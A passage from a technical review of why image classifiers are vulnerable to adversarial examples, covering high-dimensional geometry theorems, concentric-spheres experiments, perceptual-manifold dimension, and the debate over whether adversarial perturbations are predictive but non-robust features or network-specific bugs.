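A limit on curvature can protect both classes without requiring convexity. If the score's curvature, upward or downward, never exceeds K, a change of length r can lower a positive score by at most ‖∇g(x)‖r + Kr²/2, and the same limit applies to raising a negative score. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives such limits from a network's layers and uses them in training to increase the distance within which the class is guaranteed not to change. If no layer can stretch an L2 distance, the limit for the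 whole network is the sum of the layers' curvature limits, so it doesn't grow exponentially with depth as the product of AlexNet's layer bounds did.

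## Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions and an ImageNet photograph has about 150,000. Several theorems published in 2018 suggest that in spaces with this many dimensions, almost every input lies close to a decision boundary, whatever the classifier. If the theorems applied to photographs, no change to a network's design or training could get rid of adversarial examples.

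### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all points lie close to any set that fills half of the space. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

For example, in three dimensions, 10% of the surface of a ball of radius 1 lies within a height of 0.1 above or below the equator. In n dimensions, the squares of a random point's n coordinates must add up to 1, so each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√n. For n = 3,072 this is 0.018, so a height of 0.1 is about 5.5 standard deviations from the equator, and only about 3 points in 100 million lie farther away. A step of 0.1 is therefore enough to reach the equator from almost anywhere, although two random points on the surface are about 1.41 apart.

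The same holds for other ways of dividing the surface. An isoperimetric inequality states that, of all regions covering half the surface, however jagged or scattered, a half-sphere has the fewest points within a given distance of it. Theorems based on this inequality can cover every classifier at once because their proofs use only the size of a decision region, not its shape.

### From errors in noise to nearby errors

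Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to each of an image's n values, and the decision boundary is a flat surface at distance d. The noise also has a standard deviation of σ in the direction of the boundary, so the share of noisy copies that cross it is

μ = Φ(−d/σ), so that d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 2.33σ away, however many dimensions there are. But the noise has a length of about σ√n, which grows with the number of dimensions. If σ is 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away. In three dimensions the noise typically has a length of 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image its length is 5.5, or 24 times that distance, and for a 224 × 224 photograph it is 39, or 167 times. Reducing the error rate to one per million noisy copies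 moves the boundary only to 4.75σ, about twice as far away as at 1%.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested this formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. They conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as the networks' error rates in noise predict, and that the boundary needs no strange properties to explain them.

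The prediction can fail for a single image. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a panda photograph, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that class were flat, it would be 0.246 from the photograph, and a targeted attack found a "miniature poodle" image 0.189 away. But an untargeted attack found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away.

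Even if the boundary isn't flat, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far most noisy copies can be from an error. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the copies (below one half), at least half of them lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This guarantee doesn't extend to the original image. A classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. With σ at 0.1, it would misclassify about 1% of the noisy copies. A typical copy would be only 0.17 from an error, but the original would be 5.71 from one. So for clean photographs, Ford and colleagues observed the link between noise and adversarial examples in particular networks but did not prove it.

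Training experiments support the link between errors in noise and vulnerability to small adversarial perturbations. Adversarial training reduced errors in noise, and training on noisy images moderately improved robustness to small perturbations. Several published defences that relied on gradient masking did not reduce errors in noise. One exception to the link was the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples, which became more robust to small perturbations but not to noise.

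This doesn't explain why networks misclassify noisy images in the first place. Training on such images doesn't eliminate the errors. After training on CIFAR-10 images with added noise (σ = 0.15), one network correctly labelled 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the task of classifying which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A classifier could do this task perfectly just by measuring the point's distance from the centre.

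The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that moves the altered point back onto the sphere after every step, so the point keeps its true class. The nearest errors they found were on average 0.18 away from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they trained the same network on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

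They proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where μ is now the error rate on that sphere. In 500 dimensions, this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one error in ten million. Three quite different architectures came close to the limit, which means their errors were nearly as far away as their error rates allowed. To move the errors much farther away, a network would have to make vastly fewer of them.

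It could also make none. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose score, after a rotation of the input, is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1.

If a point's score is positive, the network assigns it to the outer sphere. The network classifies every point correctly if each coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. Training on 50 million points put all the coefficients in this range. Training on one million left most of them outside it, yet the network still made no errors on 20 million random points. At a random point, the squared coordinates are all small, so the score depends mainly on the average coefficient. But if one coefficient is 1.2, the point on the inner sphere that lies along that axis scores 0.2, and the network puts it on the outer sphere. An attack can move a point towards that axis, where random points almost never lie.

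*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another robust solution to the same task. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and a point on one sphere is about 1.64 from a point on the other. If we link all points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, the inner points are linked to one another and the outer points have no links. A feature computed from these links gives a nearly perfect classifier, even under attack. Labelling each point by its nearest neighbour fails because outer points are closer to inner points than to each other. High dimension therefore doesn't rule out a robust classifier here, although an ordinary method may not find one.

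On MNIST, error rates explain much less. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. They also trained a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. The network could therefore have made just as many mistakes and been about five times as robust. This is possible because digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and errors far out along a direction of high variation are a long way from most digits.

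### Theorems that cover every classifier

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended the argument to other kinds of data. If the data distribution is concentrated and the classifier makes some errors, most inputs lie close to an error. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) addresses whether an attacker can find these errors in reasonable computing time. An earlier proof had shown this for data whose values are independent of one another, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent because they usually have similar values. The 2019 results extend to quite low error rates.

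Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the assumption that the classifier makes errors. They consider images in the cube of all possible pixel values and a class whose decision region fills at most half of the cube. Their proof has three steps:

1. All the other decision regions together fill at least half of the cube.
2. By an isoperimetric inequality, nearly all of the cube lies within a distance ε of those regions. Only the small remainder is safe.
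3. If the density of the class never exceeds U times that of a uniform distribution, the share of its images in the safe part is at most U times the volume of that part.

In the L2 norm, the share of images that the classifier mislabels or that have an adversarial example within ε is therefore at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

This is the corrected form of the bound given by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*.

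If a class is spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1 and the bound at ε = 1 is 99.3%. But the images in such a class would be coloured static. If each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is instead limited to half its range, the class fills 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube and U is 2³⁰⁷². The bound stays below zero until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the distance of 22.6 between two random points in the cube.

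The bound is also weak for the L∞ norm, where it is the same as for L2. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it is below zero even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the data distribution, not the number of dimensions, is the main cause of adversarial examples.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a smooth function generates the images from d random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution. These might correspond to features such as the lighting or the shape of an object. Let L be the function's Lipschitz constant. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share that can change label within a distance η is at least

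1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. When the images are scaled to have the same average length as the lists of d random numbers, that length is about √d. If L is 1, a change of length 2 is 2% of a typical image's length when d is 10,000, but 45% when d is 20. This percentage depends on d, not on the number of pixels.

The theorem may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of images, and no label covers too many images, the guaranteed fraction of images for which one perturbation fools both is only 2δ smaller than the fraction guaranteed for a single classifier.

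The theorem covers every classifier, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if small changes don't fool people, then no smooth function of many random numbers can describe natural images accurately. In that case, the theorem would not apply to photographs.

### How much space do real classes fill?

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) examined when a robust classifier can exist. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues explain, at least one class must be "localised", meaning that nearly all of its images lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. The classes must also be well separated, because two localised classes could still lie next to each other.

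If any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can give every point the label of the nearest possible image, and no change shorter than r will alter the label of a real image. The concentric spheres are 0.3 apart, so this rule is robust to changes of up to 0.15 in any number of dimensions. Applying it to photographs would require knowing every possible photograph of each class, and a finite training set contains only some of them.

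Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how localised real classes are, using pictures of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and images from ten AI image generators, with each generator as a class. They fitted a box around each class's images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. At 32 × 32 pixels, the geometric mean of a box's sides was between 0.28 and 0.45, compared with 1 for the cube. At 96 × 96 it was only 0.05 to 0.10. With boxes this small, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing about small perturbations. Even at 32 × 32, its guarantee for the seed classes would require a root-mean-square change per value of about half the full range.

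The method behind these estimates needs more images per class than there are dimensions, so the researchers made at least 30,000 by rotating, cropping and compressing a few hundred originals. A larger set of originals might fill a larger box. Box size also doesn't show whether classes are well separated, which the researchers consider generally intractable to measure for real images.

### Larger versions of the same pictures

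They then tested whether networks become easier to fool as the same pictures get larger. They shrank high-resolution images to four sizes and trained 192 networks on them, using four architectures, with ordinary training and with three defences. The table shows the perturbation size that fooled the most robust network on 90% of the images it had originally labelled correctly. The first figure is the root-mean-square change in levels out of 255, and the figure in brackets is the L2 length.

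| Images | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 (2.9) | 2.6 (2.2) | 2.2 (3.8) | 1.7 (4.6) |
| Food | 4.5 (2.0) | 3.1 (2.7) | 2.4 (4.1) | 1.9 (5.2) |
| AI-generated images | 2.2 (0.9) | 1.6 (1.4) | 0.6 (1.1) | 0.4 (1.2) |

The change per value fell steadily on all three datasets. The L2 length of the perturbations was larger at the highest resolution than at the lowest, so the altered images were not closer to the originals by that measure. But the perturbations shrank relative to the images, because going from 64 to 400 pixels per side makes the L2 length of a typical image about 6.25 times as large, and the perturbations became only 1.3 to 2.7 times as long.

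Targeted attacks became easier too. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that, if every label covers at least a fixed share of the cube, the relative extra change needed to reach a chosen label shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows. In their tests, the ratio of the mean squared change for targeted attacks to that for untargeted attacks fell from 3.8 to 2.3 on the seeds and from 3.6 to 2.6 on food, but ended slightly higher than it began on the AI-generated images.

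The researchers leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause these trends. Earlier work suggests that the networks contribute. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, their networks became easier to fool. Copying each pixel into a block of b × b pixels multiplies all L2 distances between images by b. A classifier could average each block and then apply any rule that worked on the small images, with the same robustness relative to the images' L2 norm. An equally robust classifier was therefore still possible for the larger images, but the trained networks fell further short of it.

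### On and off the data manifold

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell focus on the fact that the data manifold has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. On this kind of account, a network works well on the manifold but is easily fooled by changes in the many directions that lead away from it, where there was no training data.

This can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial examples also occur on the data manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* notes that Stutz, Hein and Schiele found such examples in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. The errors on the concentric spheres also lay exactly on the manifold.

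The two kinds of error need different remedies. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a classifier can handle changes that leave the manifold by first replacing each input with the nearest image on the manifold. Suppose a change of length t moves an image x on the manifold to x′. The replacement is at most t from x′, because x is itself that close, so it is at most 2t from x. If no change shorter than r along the manifold alters the label, then with this step no change shorter than r/2 in any direction does. Finding the nearest natural image is hard in practice, and the step doesn't correct errors on the manifold itself.

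### Perceptual manifolds

All CIFAR-10 networks take 3,072 input values, but their robust accuracy ranges from 0% to over 70%, so the number of input values alone can't determine how robust a network is. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that the important number is the dimension of a network's perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that the network assigns to a class with probability above 0.9.

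To sample this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and move it up the gradient of the class's log-probability, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 0.9. They then measure how the samples vary. If the variances along the principal directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. The researchers also estimated the dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, a method that tends to give too low a value when the dimension is large.

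For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. The nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the natural images. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the threshold lowered to 0.8, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

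The researchers' explanation is that a set with so many dimensions fills much of the space, so every image is close to it. They illustrate this with a flat ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius. The difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6 in each direction. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, the whole difference counts towards the distance. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid covers up to R of it.

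In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. On their CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations with an average length of only 0.33 to reach a random wrong label, though they didn't require 90% confidence. The model therefore explains why the set gets closer as dimensions are added, but not why adversarial perturbations are so tiny.

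CLIP gave similar results. It has no fixed classes, so in place of a class Salvatore and colleagues used the set of all images whose representation has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the representation of a text such as "a photo of a bedroom". At full resolution, the set's participation ratio was over 135,000, and it was about the same for a string of random letters as for a meaningful description. All the samples looked like noise. But natural photographs typically have a similarity of only about 0.3 with simple descriptions, so this set leaves out most of the photographs that fit the text.

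Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, although none was trained to reduce this number. The lowest averages were about 250, still far above the value for natural images. The squared distance from random noise to the set rose from near zero for the least robust networks to about 600 for some of the most robust. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. In a few classes with participation ratios of around 100, samples from a robust network were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

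### Does the starting noise inflate the dimension?

Each sample starts as uniform noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a slight change is enough to make a network confident, the finished sample is still almost the same noise. A million images of pure uniform noise would give a measured participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size, below the full dimension because the number of samples is finite. The two ordinary networks, also measured on up to a million samples, gave almost exactly these figures. The participation ratio may therefore mostly describe the starting images.

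Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements starting from natural images. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and correlated strongly with them. They didn't repeat the dimension measurements. For an ordinary network, samples that started as photographs would stay close to those photographs, so their participation ratio would probably be far below 3,060.

A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so any image inside the cube that it confidently labels "cat" has a small ball of other such images around it, extending in all 3,072 directions. The perceptual manifold of a robust network therefore has full dimension too. A participation ratio of 250 means that the samples vary mostly in a limited number of directions, but it doesn't imply that the set is as thin as the model's flat ellipsoids.

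The correlation with robustness could arise because sensitivity to small changes raises the participation ratio, rather than because high dimension makes networks sensitive. A sensitive network becomes confident after only a small change to the noise, so its samples stay spread out in all directions. For a robust network, the noise has to change much more, and those larger changes may follow a few shared patterns. The fixed 90% threshold adds to the difference. Robust networks typically give correctly labelled test images a probability of only 60–70%, so they need an unusually strong example of the class to reach 90%, while ordinary networks do not.

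The relation is also loose for moderately robust networks. One network had a robust accuracy of 43%, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, which is close to the maximum. A stronger test would be to train networks to have low participation ratios without showing them adversarial examples, as CURE did for curvature, and then measure their robust accuracy.

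## Are the perturbations real patterns in the data that people cannot see?

Tanay and Griffin's tilted classifier is fragile because it gives a large weight to a direction that doesn't help predict the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the directions that fool real networks do help predict it. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network uses any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. A small perturbation can reverse such a pattern while leaving a cat's ears and tail as they were.

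### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into one number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

where E is the average over all images. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst perturbation δ within the budget to each image:

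E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose an image has only two values. The first averages 1 in cats and −1 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages 0.03 in cats and −0.03 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of the first value gives the right label for 84% of images, and the sign of the second for 99.9%. A value's usefulness is its average product with the label (+1 for cats, −1 for dogs), after scaling it to a standard deviation of 1 across an equal mix of both classes. The first value's usefulness is 0.71 and the second's is 0.95. If an attacker can change each value by 0.1, the first's usefulness falls only to 0.64, but the second's falls to −2.2, and its sign almost always gives the wrong label.

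The most accurate classifier for these data weights each value by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 300. This classifier is as steep as a tilted one, but here the steep direction is also the most predictive. Ilyas and colleagues analysed data of this kind and found that a slightly simplified form of robust training learns the correct averages but acts as if the variances were larger. One setting of their formula raises the variances from 1 and 0.0001 to about 1.19 and 0.10. The weight on the second value then drops from 300 to 0.3, so the classifier relies much less on the more predictive value.

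### A training set with fewer fragile features

Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network to select them. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an L2 perturbation budget of 0.5, and took the activations in its last hidden layer as the features it uses.

For each training image x, they then picked another training image at random, adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the robust network gave it nearly the same representation as x, and labeled the result with x's label. Because the starting image was random, anything left over from it should be unrelated to that label. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network's representations.

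| Training method and images | Unaltered test images | Attacked, L2 0.25 | Attacked, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Training on the altered images with the same method raised robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.25 from 4.5% to 48.2%. A network's brittleness under ordinary training therefore depends on the data. New networks with other architectures gave the same result, so the altered images don't simply encode the first network's weights.

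The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the networks with AutoAttack. With an L2 limit of 0.5, robust accuracy was about 19%, close to the original figure. With an L∞ limit of 4/255, which allows an L2 length of up to 0.87, robust accuracy was 12.4% in one test. Li and colleagues conclude that changing the data is not enough to make a network reliably robust.

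### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The second experiment tests whether fragile features are enough on their own to classify photographs. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new label for each training image. In one version the label is random. In the other, each class has a fixed partner, so every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
3. Use PGD to perturb each image, by an L2 length of at most 0.5, so that the network gives it the new label.
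4. Train a new network on the perturbed images with their new labels, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

To a person, the second version looks like cats labelled "deer" and dogs labelled "frog". Someone who learned from it would call every cat a deer and get every test image wrong. The new network got 43.7% right when trained on this version and 63.3% when trained with random labels, compared with 10% for guessing. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and fish, with an L2 limit of 3. Accuracy was 64.4% with fixed partners and 87.9% with random labels, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

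These results are surprising because the perturbation is the only thing in a picture of a cat that fits the label "deer". If the perturbation exploited a quirk of the first network, learning to associate it with deer would not help the new network recognise ordinary photographs of deer. Since the new network does recognise many of them, those photographs must contain some of the same pattern.

The new network could instead have learned to call anything cat-shaped a "deer", which would have worked perfectly on its training images. To measure this, Ilyas and colleagues tested it on ordinary images whose labels they had shifted in the same way. Its answers matched only 16.2% of the shifted labels, so it relied more on the faint patterns than on the shapes. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the result reversed, and the answers matched 5.8% of the correct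 labels and 65.5% of the shifted ones.

The relabelling experiment also distinguishes predictive patterns from mere tilting, which the formal definition does not. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs features that combine a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. In the tilted score x₁ + 100x₂, for example, x₁ separates cats from dogs while x₂ predicts nothing. An attacker fools this classifier by lowering x₂ in cats and raising it in dogs. A new classifier trained on the altered images, with the labels swapped, could learn that a positive x₁ means "dog", which is wrong for ordinary images, or that a negative x₂ means "dog", which is no better than chance. The networks in the experiment did better than chance, which neither rule would allow.

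If the patterns belong to the data, they can explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Networks that learn from similar photographs find many of the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns for one network also reverses them for another. This would hold even for networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with fixed partner labels. As the explanation predicts, the first network's perturbations more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images, though five architectures are a small sample.

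### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

If fragile features help a network classify ordinary images, a network that ignores them should lose some accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for an artificial dataset with one strong feature and many weak ones.

Let the label be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

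If an attacker lowers every weak feature of a cat by 0.06, the average of those features falls from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier that relies on this average is right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature stays 95% accurate.

No other classifier can be both very accurate and robust on these data. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99% of 10,000 cats and 99% of 10,000 dogs. For 500 of the dogs, the strong feature wrongly points to "cat". The classifier makes at most 100 mistakes on dogs, so it calls at most a fifth of these 500 "cat". An attacker then gives every cat the weak features of a dog. For 9,500 of the altered cats, the strong feature still points to "cat", and the classifier cannot distinguish them from the 500 misleading dogs. It therefore calls at most a fifth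 of them, or 1,900, "cat". The other 500 altered cats look like typical dogs, and a classifier that has made all 100 of its mistakes on the misleading dogs must call these cats "dog", so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, Tsipras and colleagues' bound is

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × ordinary error rate.

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 76%, and one with 100% ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of 0%. More training data would not help, because the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy comes from the data distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, on data of this kind, ordinary training of a linear classifier gives more than 99% ordinary accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on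 both.

Real networks often show a similar trade-off. In the CIFAR-10 results above, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8%. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy with few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it with the full datasets. They also trained linear classifiers on MNIST using only the features most strongly correlated with the label. These classifiers were robust without adversarial training, and adding more weakly correlated features made them more accurate but less robust.

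*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet networks. According to its fitted formula, the perturbations that fool a network shrink by about two-thirds in L∞ size as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The networks also differ in architecture, so higher accuracy may not be the cause.

The theorem assumes data on which no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate, so it does not show that the trade-off is inevitable for photographs. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one. Adversarial training finds the robust one by making the classifier ignore a predictive but fragile value.

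*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) offers a related explanation. It attributes the accuracy that models lose when they are made robust to shortcuts that work only in the setting the training data came from, and it proposes relying on features that cause the label instead. This argument addresses changes of setting, but a pattern could predict the label in every setting and still be easy for an attacker to reverse.

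### Did the second network just copy the first?

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several responses to Ilyas and colleagues. Two questioned what the new networks had learned from the relabelled images.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift an image's value by 0.1 toward the class on its label. With random labels, half of the images labelled "cat" are cats, with a shifted value of 1.1, and half are dogs, with a shifted value of −0.9, so their average is 0.1. The images labelled "dog" average −0.1, and a new network can learn the robust feature from this small difference.

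Fixed partner labels prevent this. If every dog becomes a "cat", the robust feature has a value of about −0.9 in all the images labelled "cat" and points to the wrong class. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features only. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% when trained with random labels, but only 6.8%, below chance, with fixed partners. Robust features could account for a good part of the 63.3% in the random-label version, but Goh found no sign that they contributed to the 43.7% in the fixed-partner version.

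Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations. He trained a network briefly, until it was 63.1% accurate on test images, and used it to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images the first had labelled wrongly, with their wrong labels. The new network was 49.7% accurate on ordinary test images. In another test, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, for example a dress as an "8". A second network trained on these pictures and labels recognised 91% of real digits.

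Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network passes on what it has learned to another through its outputs. The original team largely accepted this description in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may call a horse on grass a "frog", and a new network can learn the association from that mistake. But the team argued that the new network would do well on ordinary images only if the features it inherited were useful there. Wallace's results do show that wrong labels can carry a lot of information, so a network can learn from them even without adversarial perturbations.

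### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for perturbations that fool one network without using patterns that other networks recognise. He trained a ResNet-18 as the target and ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights. Each step of his search made the target more confident in the wrong label and the other ten more confident in the correct one. He then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment with each class assigned a fixed wrong label.

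| Perturbations | Fool the target | Fool a new network | Accuracy after relabelling, correct labels | Accuracy after relabelling, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 8/255, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞ 8/255, Nakkiran | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2 2.5, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2 2.5, Nakkiran | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fooled the target network but rarely fooled a new one. Networks trained on the relabelled images learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels, as a person would. These perturbations therefore seem to exploit quirks of one network rather than predictive patterns in the data. Nakkiran's L2 limit was five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, so the accuracies from the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

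Nakkiran built a dataset with no fragile patterns, at least if fragility is defined by the data alone. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. He suggests that fitting the wrong labels makes the network change its output too sharply between similar images.

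Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed that repairing faults such as overfitting would not remove the adversarial examples that come from useful features. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from such features, or that the dataset alone is responsible. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because the perturbations that didn't transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing useful.

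The relabelling experiment with fixed partners is strong evidence that CIFAR-10 contains fragile patterns that predict the labels and that ordinary networks use them. It doesn't measure how many adversarial examples depend on these patterns, and Nakkiran's results show that some do not. The patterns remain one explanation among several. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* lists them beside near-linearity, boundary tilting and high dimension, and proposes a geometric cause instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise because networks represent many features in few dimensions.

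### Do the patterns help with other tasks?

A pattern can predict labels without being much use for anything else. Li and colleagues tested this with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give two altered versions of the same picture similar representations, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They used each method to train networks on images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, as selected by networks trained with labels. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got with natural images.

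On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method, including ordinary training with labels, was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.65 with labels but only 0.14 with a diffusion model, while robust features gave 0.88 and 0.86, respectively. Non-robust features taken from networks trained without labels also worked poorly with other methods.

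Adversarial examples also transferred well between three architectures trained with labels but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular training method, not "real" features.

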